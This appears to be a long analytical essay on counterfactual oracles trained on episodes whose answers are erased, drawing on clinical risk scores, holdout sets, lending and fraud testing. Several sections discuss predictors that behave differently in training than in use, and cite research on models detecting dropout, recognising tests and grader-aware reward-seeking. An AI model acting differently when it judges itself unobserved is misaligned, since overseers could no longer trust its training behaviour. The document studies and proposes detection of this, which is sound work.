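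Christiano's argument in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* implies that no cue can exist if the operators choose the training episodes at random after the network has answered. Any feature of a question is then equally common in erased and read episodes. A predictor that answers 10.5 to some share of the questions in read episodes will answer 10.5 to the same share in erased episodes, where each such answer has a loss of (10.5 − 6)² = 20.25.

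The argument requires the operators to draw the episodes to erase in a way that the network can't predict. If they erase every tenth answer and the questions carry serial numbers, the network can predict each erasure from the serial number. The argument also requires enough erased episodes. Suppose a certain phrase appears in one question in 500, and operators erase one answer in ten. After 300 erased episodes, there is still a 55% chance that none of them contained the phrase, although people have probably read about five answers to questions that did. Some features, such as next year's date, appear in no training episode.

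A bigger gap lies in the training software. Christiano's argument covers the network's original answer, but to update the weights, many training programs run the network again on the stored question and compare this second answer with the outcome. If the outcome takes three months to arrive, the weights have usually changed in the meantime, so the program needs a fresh pass to work out how to adjust them. This second pass happens after the draw and only in erased episodes, so anything that distinguishes it from the first is a cue that the episode was erased. A switching predictor could answer 10.5 in the first pass of every episode and 6 in the second, and its training loss would be zero if the program scored only the second answers. Scoring the stored first answers would expose it.

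The two passes often differ. The training program may put the question into a different template, or leave in a field showing that the outcome is known. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning for language models, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same word different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the probabilities were close, but after "The problem states", the answering program continued with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

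Such small differences can stop training from carrying over to the answers. In a smaller model, the researchers checked whether each update moved the probabilities of sampled words in the intended direction. With the usual pair of programs, 17.3% of the probabilities moved the wrong way. With software that made the two passes identical, none did. This shows that the second pass can improve without a matching improvement in the first, even if nothing in the network recognises a cue. It doesn't show that a network can use rounding errors to tell that it is in training.

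### Can a network notice dropout?

Dropout is a more regular difference between the passes. It sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off when the network is in use. A network that could detect dropout could therefore use it to tell training passes from the passes that produce answers people read.

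Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested for this ability in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They used eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. While a model processed a prompt, they changed its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, at every word of one sentence. They either applied dropout or added Gaussian noise, random amounts drawn from a bell curve. Then they asked the model a question with two possible answers. They repeated each experiment at least 1,000 times.

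In the first task, the models had to say which of two sentences had been altered. Once the alteration was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The models could still answer easy questions about the content of both sentences, so they weren't choosing the altered sentence regardless of the question.

When there was no alteration and models had only one sentence to judge, none reported an alteration more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths at which a model could still answer easy questions, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

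Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Qwen3-32B answered "dropout" almost regardless of what the researchers had done. When they offered the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it correctly called noise "jitter" in 86.7% of cases. It showed no such pattern with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Most of the other models improved when the prompt included labelled examples. Three models in total averaged more than 75%.

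According to their technical manuals, none of these models was trained with either kind of alteration. A model trained with dropout would have a reason to react to it. Fornasiere and colleagues note that if the expected answer differs from the one the model judges best, the model can avoid a damaging update by giving the expected answer in training, and can still give the one it judges best in use. For company 20, the expected answer would be 6 and the other 10.5. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether training with dropout makes a model better at recognising it.

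Their thresholds also suggest that ordinary dropout may be hard to notice. At a rate of 10%, a common setting, six of the eight models did no better than chance at finding the altered sentence. The models could also compare that sentence with the normal text around it, whereas dropout in training affects the whole input. Many recent language models don't use dropout, although Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does. Designers who worry about this cue can use dropout in both passes or in neither.

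### Recognising tests and training tasks

Current models can also pick up cues in a prompt's text about whether it comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from safety and capability tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The models relied partly on writing style, since all of them rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

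Models don't always mention what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

A switching predictor needs to recognise training, which is different from recognising a test. The best evidence on recognising training is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report published in June 2026. Anthropic concludes there that the model "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In some coding tasks used for training, the model's internal activations often represented the idea that a grader would judge its work, but they rarely did so in Anthropic's own everyday use of the model.

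Anthropic then suppressed these activations during training tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and the graders gave it lower scores. A cue to training was therefore causing part of the behaviour that training rewarded, as it would in a switching predictor. The affected habits mostly concerned presentation, and Anthropic saw no sign that suppressing the activations made the model seriously misaligned. The cue wasn't the whole explanation, because rewriting training prompts to look like real use made the habits less common but reduced the activations only modestly.

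Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 counts cases in which the model mentioned a grader when the prompt hadn't. This happened in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. The rate in alignment tasks was around 5% at the end of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks similar reasoning, which it calls "verbalized metagaming", and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

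These training tasks came from a different source than real requests, so a model could recognise them from their prompts. Erased questions, however, come from the same stream as questions whose answers people read. Even a model as perceptive as Mythos 5 can't identify an erased question from its prompt if the program scores the original answer, though it may well notice if the program reformats the question for a second pass.

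### Training on history instead

Designers could avoid erasures by training on historical records from before anyone had an oracle. But Rubi and Johannes observed that such records leave open whether the predictor will describe a world without its answer, which for company 20 gives 6, or the real world, which gives 10.5. They add a third possibility, in which the predictor takes into account that people will read some oracle's forecast but doesn't identify that oracle with itself. This gives 7.8 if the predictor assumes that the other oracle publishes 6. All three fit a history in which the company always earned 6.

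Random erasure can rule out some functions that historical records can't. For example, a predictor might answer 10.5 whenever the input shows that investors are waiting for its forecast. No historical record contradicts this, because investors never waited for an oracle in those years. They do wait in erased episodes, and the company then earns 6, so each such answer adds 20.25 to the loss. Erased episodes constrain the predictor here because they occur in the same circumstances as the episodes in which its answer is read.

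In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman compares erasure to exploration, in which a learning system deliberately tries actions it would not otherwise take. Without erasures, the records contain no case of people receiving a blank answer. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated learner could also use episodes in which people got the answer to some other question, because an answer about the weather reveals as little about company 20 as a blank one. This provides far more data, but the learner must treat an irrelevant answer and a missing one as equivalent. People may respond differently to a missing answer if they notice that it is missing and wait for it.

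### A different aim or a false belief

Rubi and Johannes distinguish two kinds of predictor that can give an answer of 6, based on whether the hypothetical world is in the predictor's objective or in its beliefs. One has a counterfactual objective. It represents the real world correctly, including the fact that people will read its answer, but aims to describe a world in which they don't. The other aims to describe the real world but falsely believes that nobody will read its answer.

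A predictor that aims at the real world can fit the training episodes only if it is quite wrong about how often people read its answers. Suppose it correctly expects people to read nine answers in ten. It then answers 9.52, as the unflagged network did, and is off by 3.52 in every erased episode. Training only on erased episodes therefore pushes it towards acting as if nobody ever reads its answers.

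The two predictors could give different answers if the input contained strong new evidence that people do read the answers. If that evidence raised the second predictor's estimate to 50%, it would answer 7.29, while the first would still answer 6. The evidence would have to be of a kind missing from the erased episodes, since otherwise training would already have penalised the second predictor for changing its answer.

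Rubi and Johannes would prefer a predictor with the false belief. If it doesn't represent its influence on the world, it has no reason to use that influence. A predictor with a counterfactual objective is like someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer that impresses the listeners.

They also think the false belief is much harder to produce. Engineers would have to find and remove the network's representation of its own role, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never infer that role. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might let the network work out its role again. They consider random erasure a more practical way to get a counterfactual objective. One of their concerns is that nobody can check predictions about a hypothetical world, so training might favour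 versions of that world that are easy to predict. Erased episodes make it possible to check predictions about a world where this one answer goes unread, but not about a world without oracles.

Rubi and Johannes concede that a system's aims, beliefs and way of making decisions can't be cleanly separated. In a network trained only on erased episodes, the loss depends on the answer of 6 and not on the aim or the belief.

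### Which fitting function do networks learn?

No published experiment appears to have tested this on erasure. The network with 26 companies had no cue to respond to. The evidence comes from other tasks.

A common argument is that training favours simple functions. Rubi and Johannes use it to suggest that an oracle will report its honest estimate of each probability, because finding the highest-scoring report would require the same estimate plus a further calculation. The same reasoning favours the steady predictor over the switching one, which also has to check the cue and work out the reaction. But a function that looks simple to a person may not be the easiest for a network to learn.

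Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which would be a compact way to make those predictions, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of the true forces and examined its predictions for the rest.

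It predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula to summarise its predictions, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time, so the search method was able to find it.

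The same study looked at networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. They had kept the distinctions that mattered for the training loss and neglected others. An oracle trained on erased episodes could similarly fail to distinguish "people will not read this" from "people may read this", because its training loss never requires it to.

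*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to design choices. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their networks then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler had. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it computed something like Newton's forces.

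Both kinds of network can continue an undisturbed orbit, but they would respond differently if a passing star knocked the planet off course. Which kind the researchers got depended on how much of the past the network received. Evidence about an oracle with one architecture may therefore not apply to an oracle with another, even if both are trained on the same episodes with erased answers.

Networks can learn to compute counterfactuals if the loss requires them. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) generated data from the equation y = βx + u, where u is random noise. They showed a transformer several pairs of x and y, picked one pair, and asked what y would have been with a different x and the same noise. The transformer learned to answer accurately, and it did better when its training data covered a wider variety of equations, including on test equations drawn from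 a different distribution. But the simulation supplied the true counterfactual answer for every training example, and no real record of company 20 could supply that answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a more direct way to distinguish functions that agree in training. Suppose a language model learns that its grader prefers a particular coding style and then adopts that style. The paper points out that the model might be pleasing the grader, or it might have inferred that the user wants that style too. The researchers therefore train the model further on synthetic documents to instil contrasting beliefs, so that pleasing the grader and serving the user call for different behaviour. An oracle whose loss is the distance between its answer and a measured profit has no grader with separate preferences to please, so the method matters most for oracles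 trained by reinforcement learning on graded answers.

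## What do predictors already in use show?

Hospitals, lenders and payment firms train predictors on records of their own past decisions. These predictors are much simpler than an oracle, but people act on their answers. The way the records were produced has often determined which hypothetical situation those answers apply to, without anyone choosing it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's probability of death, and doctors would treat low-risk patients at home. Zezulka and Genin's asthma example comes from this project: asthma patients looked safe because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The predictions were meant to describe a world in which the patient goes home, but the models learned one in which the patient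 gets the hospital's usual care.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that researchers found the problem because one of the methods they were testing produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Neural networks were more accurate. On one dataset their AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical model. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to repair it, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they got aggressive treatment.

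Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but the records rarely show what happens to an asthma patient without intensive care. They therefore can't be used to find the right value or to measure how far the model understates the risk without that care. Testing the model on patients left out of training wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because hospitals had treated them in the same way.

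Erasing the answers would not have helped, because the project had not yet put any model into use and every episode was in effect already an erased one. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous, and they send asthma patients to intensive care with or without a score. The hospitals needed to know how patients would fare without that treatment, but erased episodes only show what happens when people don't have the model's answer.

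### Four meanings of one risk score

*From algorithms to action* (2024) points out that such models assume doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Analysts can change this assumption, often without meaning to, through the way they handle patients who start a treatment after the prediction. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, compared four ways of doing this, using 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis. Of these, 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year figures are:

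| How the analyst handles transplants | What the figure means | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and counts every death | Risk of dying if transplants stay as available as they were | 43% |
| Counts a transplant as an event, like a death | Chance of dying or getting a transplant | 95% |
| Counts only deaths before a transplant | Chance of dying without having had a transplant | 34% |
| Estimates what would have happened without transplants | Risk of dying if nobody got a transplant | 59–62% |

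All four figures come from the same patients, and each can be correct. But a doctor who took 43% as the risk without a transplant would understate it by 16 to 19 percentage points. Only the last figure is suitable for deciding whether to give a transplant, since the other three apply only if transplants continue as before.

It is also the hardest to estimate. Doctors had chosen who got a kidney, so the analysts had to assume that their data covered everything relevant to that choice. In two of their four estimates they corrected for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, but anything else that influenced the doctors could still bias the result. The range of 59% to 62% reflects differences between estimation methods and doesn't include this uncertainty.

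Training only on untreated patients differs from training only on erased episodes, because doctors decide who goes untreated, whereas a random draw decides which episodes are erased. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters, using a New Zealand model built from data on more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. This doesn't mean that she should stop taking it. Doctors probably prescribed the medication to people with past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't receive as an input. Training only on people without medication would again give about 8%, because the doctors' choices would still determine who was in that group.

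The mistake is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies on predicting how patients will fare on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. The developers of QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins, did not account for statins that people started after the prediction. A person's score may therefore be low only because doctors would later treat them.

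*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, ideally trained on randomised trials. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that it is overstated to call non-causal prediction models futile or harmful, because such models aim to predict an outcome, not to show what would change it. This is a good defence of a score that a hospital uses to plan its beds, which only needs to predict risk under the care the hospital actually gives, but a poor defence of a score that doctors use to decide whether to give that care.

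### Refitting a score that doctors have already used

Even a score that starts out with the right meaning can lose it at the first update. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) write the second model's target as 𝔼[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))], where Y is the outcome, X is what the model knows about a patient, ρ₀ is the old score, and do(...) means that someone calculates that score and sends it to doctors. Once the new score replaces the old one, doctors no longer receive ρ₀, so the new score describes a situation that no longer exists.

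In the alarm simulation by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, refitting the predictor replaced a high prediction with a low one as soon as staff had acted on the high one. Liley and colleagues prove that if higher scores bring stronger interventions and these lower the risk, there is exactly one score that refitting leaves unchanged. If doctors respond too strongly to scores near that value, the scores never settle there and end up alternating between two values.

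Even a score that settles can mislead. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, because that score prompts just enough treatment to bring the risk down to 30%. But a doctor who knew that the untreated risk was 50% would treat the patient more strongly.

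Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can look it up. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. Version 4 was meant to predict admissions in a world where doctors have no score, but it learned to predict them in a world where doctors have version 3. The records can't show how much these predictions differ, because the health service calculated version 3 for almost everyone and left no random group without it.

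As a practical fix, the developers suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 40%, and version 4 gives 25% because doctors had been reducing that risk, the doctor still sees 40%. In their tests, this made the scores slightly less accurate. The fix would also keep the score at 40% if a new treatment had permanently lowered the risk. Other health services may not have considered the question, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use may lack a plan for updates.

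### Patients without a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a method much closer to erasure. Shortly before each update, the health service picks some patients at random and calculates no score for them. Doctors treat this holdout set according to their usual practice, with every treatment available, and the next model trains only on these patients. That model therefore learns about a world in which doctors treat patients without a score.

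Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set. Their doctors saw the score and decided against treatment, perhaps for reasons missing from the records.

A holdout set shares some weaknesses with erasure. Doctors who have used a score for years may apply what they learned from it to patients without one, much as investors act on last month's forecasts. The health service could assign some doctors only to unscored patients, but this works only if those doctors forget between updates the habits they formed using the score.

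Choosing the size of the holdout set involves a trade-off. If there are N patients and n of them go without a score, the expected number of bad outcomes is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average for a patient with a score trained on n others. A larger holdout set leaves more people unscored but improves the score for everyone else. If k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the average with a perfectly trained score, setting the derivative to zero gives

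n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

Four times as many patients therefore need a holdout set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked through an example on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000 pregnancies between updates. One estimation method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another gave 13,313, so about 3% of the women would go without a score. The expected totals over five years were 8,172 and 8,164 cases, so adding about 3,000 women to the holdout set changed the total by only eight cases. The curve relating training size to accuracy came from synthetic data, so these numbers are an illustration, not a recommendation for a real clinic.

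They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with well-chosen holdout sets and frequent enough updates, the total loss from inaccurate and missing scores can grow in proportion to N^(2/3). If the health service never updates the score, or refits it on scored patients, the loss grows at least in proportion to N.

### Is it wrong to withhold a score?

A holdout set withholds a useful score from some patients, which conflicts with a doctor's duty to use whatever would help them. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) reply that the alternatives also harm patients. An old score becomes less accurate as medicine and the population change, and a score refitted on treated patients underestimates their risk. These errors affect everyone who gets a score, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to a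 small group.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients and would bias the next score. Selecting patients without their consent would avoid this bias but override their autonomy. It would also strain the doctor's duty to be truthful, because patients would reasonably expect a score if one were available. Selecting whole hospitals at random would give all patients in a hospital the same care, but the quality of that care would depend on where they lived.

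Researchers usually justify a randomised trial by uncertainty about which treatment is better. That can't justify a holdout set, because nobody would keep using a score that made no difference. Chislett and colleagues answer that the purpose of a holdout set is to preserve a benefit that would otherwise fade, whereas the purpose of a trial is to gain knowledge. Their justification is therefore the welfare of other patients, and it weakens as the loss to the unscored patients grows.

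Withholding a SPARRA score probably does little harm, because an emergency admission may be months away and the score is only one of many things a doctor considers. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable for SPARRA, but they call one for the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics. That model recalculates the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, and a patient could die if a warning is missed. It would also be wrong to ask these patients for consent, because they are too vulnerable.

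Inaccurate scores tend to do the most damage in the same cases where missing scores would. The port that did not erase predictions during its crisis weeks faced the same conflict.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can describe the wrong world and still pass the usual accuracy tests after doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

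Suppose, for example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. When the centre starts to use the model, survival in the fast-growing group falls from 50% to 30%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more. The model had learned to predict survival when everyone is treated, although the centre needed predictions for patients left untreated.

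The model's probabilities are now wrong, since it still predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients of whom only 30% survive. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors use it, meaning that its probabilities match how often the outcome happens, it is useless for their decisions. Such a model either changed nobody's treatment or changed only treatments that made no difference. Their proofs cover simple cases in which everyone or no one got the treatment before the model was used.

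An oracle trained on episodes in which its answers are erased should be wrong when its answers are read, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's network was. To test whether a medical model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues would give it to randomly chosen caregivers, withhold it from others, and compare their patients' outcomes.

### Loans, bail and blocked payments

In lending, bail and fraud prevention, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve 40% of applicants who have little credit history, relying on interviews that nobody records. Of the approved applicants, 10% default, so a model trained on past loans predicts 10% for everyone with little credit history. The bank wants to know what the default rate would be if it lent to all of them. If 35% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, that rate is 25%. The bank's records can't establish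 this, because they are consistent with any rate from 4% to 64%.

A bail judge must release a defendant to learn whether that defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues relied on the fact that some New York City judges release more defendants than others, although their cases are similar. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had a model choose which of these to detain until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. Everyone the model left free had a recorded outcome, so the researchers could compare its choices with the stricter judges' choices. The method can't test a policy of releasing people whom even the lenient judges had detained.

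Payment firms can randomise the decision itself by letting through a small random share of the payments that their fraud model would block. Michael Manapat of Stripe described this method in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. If the model flags 10,000 payments, the firm might let 500 of them through and find that 300 of those are fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 4,000 of the 10,000 came from honest customers, but it has let through 300 frauds that it could have stopped. The firm can also let borderline payments through more often than obvious frauds, if it corrects for the unequal rates with inverse-probability weighting.

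This looks like erasure, but the firm withholds an action, whereas an erasure withholds an answer. When a firm lets a flagged payment through, it learns what happens if that payment goes through. When an erasure hides a forecast, people can still do whatever they think best without it. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors without a score treat 40% of such patients. A holdout set would give a risk of

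0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%,

but a trial that withheld the treatment itself would give 60%. A doctor who is deciding whether to treat needs the 60%.

Secrecy also matters less when the draw controls the action. The firm's staff can read the fraud score of a payment they let through, as long as they don't act on it, whereas an oracle's erased answer has to stay hidden.

Online advertising gives firms many more chances to randomise their actions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013), Bottou, Peters and colleagues studied the ads above the results of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. People clicked on the top ad 6.2% of the time when the second ad had a low quality score and 7.5% of the time when it had a high one, which suggested that a better second ad helped the first. But when the researchers separated top ads by quality score, the click rate was lower with a better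 second ad, at 4.8% instead of 5.1% for the weaker top ads and 15.6% instead of 18.1% for the stronger ones. Good ads tend to appear together on searches by people who want to buy something, which hid the competition between the ads.

Other differences between searches could reverse the relationship again, so Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the threshold that an ad must pass to appear above the search results. They could then reweight the recorded clicks to estimate what would have happened under other thresholds close to those they had tried. The estimates describe users' immediate responses. Advertisers may change their bids over the following weeks if a new threshold becomes permanent, and varying the threshold from one search to the next doesn't show how they would.

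## How could a divergence be detected?

In the pneumonia project, researchers found the asthma error because one of their models produced rules that people could read. An oracle's operators may have no such model, so they have to look for errors in its answers, in the outcomes, or in the network's internal activity. One possible fault is that the answers people read differ from what the erased episodes support, as with a switching predictor, which answers one way in training and another in use. Another is that the erased episodes don't show the world the designers intended, in which case even a perfectly trained oracle gives the wrong answer. The least demanding tests check whether the oracle answers in use as it did in training. Checking whether the erased episodes match the intended world takes experiments, which need far more data.

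### Can anything in the input reveal an erasure?

Operators can start by trying to predict the draw. They train a separate classifier on everything the network receives, including timestamps, serial numbers and formatting, to guess which episodes were erased, then test it on episodes it hasn't seen. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random erased episode above a random read one. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. If the draw is unpredictable, the AUC should be close to 0.5. With 1,000 erased and 9,000 read episodes, random variation rarely moves it by more than 0.02.

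The port erased answers in 10% of calm weeks but only 1% of crises. If the input shows which weeks are crises, a classifier that predicts erasure from the input can reach an AUC of 0.60, which is far too high to be chance. But the network can then also tell the weeks apart, so it learns the right average for each kind. The harm came when the input didn't show the crisis and the network answered 99 instead of 92. In that case the classifier scores 0.5, no better than chance. Operators should therefore run a second classifier on whatever else they have recorded, such as weather reports and staff rotas, although it can't find a cause that nobody recorded.

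A classifier also misses rare cues. A phrase that occurs in one in 500 read questions and in no erased ones raises the AUC only to 0.501. For such cues, a list of the features that never occur in the erased episodes is more useful than a classifier.

If the training program runs the network a second time on each stored question, operators can also run the answering program and the training program on one saved copy of the weights and compare the results. If the network predicts a profit of 10.5 for company 20 in one program and 6 in the other, it is responding to something that differs between the programs. This check doesn't require the actual outcomes, so operators can run it on the day they ask the question.

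### Fresh erased episodes

Next, the operators set aside some erased episodes that played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the network. They compare the network's original answers in those episodes with what happened. Suppose company 20 still earns 6 on average when nobody reads a forecast, but its profit now varies randomly with a standard deviation σ of 10. The operators need about 8σ²/δ² episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a predictor answered 10.5, its error would be 4.5, and they would need about 40 episodes.

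A good score shows that the answers fit the world in the erased episodes, but not whether that world is the intended one. When two oracles have separate draws, the profits in each one's erased episodes average 9.52, so each oracle answers 9.52 and passes. The port's answer of 99 passes for the same reason. Collecting more episodes would only make the agreement look stronger.

Read episodes are far more common, but scoring them favours the wrong predictor. An oracle that correctly answers 6 for the unread world appears to be off by 1.8 once people have read its answer, while a switching predictor's 10.5 appears to be perfect. A predictor's accuracy can also rise over time without the predictor improving. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 201 people in which an AI repeatedly predicted whether players would take one box or two. When it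 always predicted two, its accuracy rose because the players changed their behaviour.

### Changing what the erasure hides

To compare the erased episodes with the intended world, operators have to vary the erasure and see whether outcomes change. They could hide one oracle's answer or every oracle's, for a day or for weeks, with or without warning. A random draw decides which version each episode gets. If the two groups are equally large, each needs about 16σ²/δ² episodes, twice the earlier number, because both averages are now uncertain. With a standard deviation of 10, three cases from earlier sections need these sample sizes:

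| Comparison | Average outcomes | Episodes in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Company 20: a separate draw for each of two oracles, or one draw that hides both answers | 9.52 and 6 | 129 |
| The port: staff find the forecast missing, or know in advance not to expect one | 87 and 92 | 64 |
| A company whose investors act on last week's forecast: one hidden week, or the second of two | 7.32 and 6 | 918 |

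If two firms each erase one answer in ten by independent draws, they erase both in 1% of episodes. Collecting 129 joint erasures would then take about 12,900 episodes, or 35 years at one question a day. With a shared draw that erased both answers one time in ten, it would take about 1,290 episodes.

Operators can halve the number of joint erasures they need by comparing them with the oracle's own answer of 9.52 instead of with a second group, provided that fresh episodes have already confirmed that answer for ordinary erasures. They can also reduce noise by subtracting the part of company 20's profit that is explained by profits elsewhere in the industry. If that part accounts for three quarters of the variance, the required sample size falls to a quarter.

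The 918 two-week blackouts in the last row are practical only if the operators can spread them over many similar companies. Even then, if a recession hits all the companies in the same week, a hundred blackouts provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

If the joint erasures average about 6 and the ordinary ones about 9.5, the operators know that other forecasts are still influencing their erased episodes, and roughly by how much. Finding no gap is harder to interpret, because a real gap of 3.52 could easily go unnoticed when the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3.2, as it does with 20 episodes in each group.

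No sample, however large, can show what would happen under conditions that the operators can't create. A bank's trading model may run in both groups, and both may include a factory built five years ago because of a forecast. Equal averages would then show only that hiding more answers makes no difference today, and the outcomes could still be very different from those in a world without oracles.

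### The flag on and the flag off

The remaining tests rely mostly on the oracle's answers and need few new outcomes. For an oracle with an erasure flag, Armstrong suggested comparing the predictions made with and without the flag. For company 20, a network trained on all episodes predicts 6 with the flag and 10.5 without it. The operators can infer from this difference of 4.5 that investors' reactions push profits up here. But the reaction to the answer they would publish is smaller. If they publish 6, the company earns 7.8, which is only 1.8 more.

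The comparison means little unless both settings of the flag occurred in training. In the simple network whose cue was always 1 in training, setting the cue to 0 changed its answer for company 20 from 6 to about −6, even though the network had learned nothing about investors. Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because the network may be ignoring its flag or the investors may really not react.

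Even with proper training, the difference between the two answers can depend on accidents such as the network's starting weights. For the share that trades at 100 without a forecast and at 120 or 80 after one, the difference could be 20 in either direction. Subtracting the answers also removes any influence that affects both equally, such as an analyst's newsletter that investors read in every episode.

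### Asking about the hypothetical world

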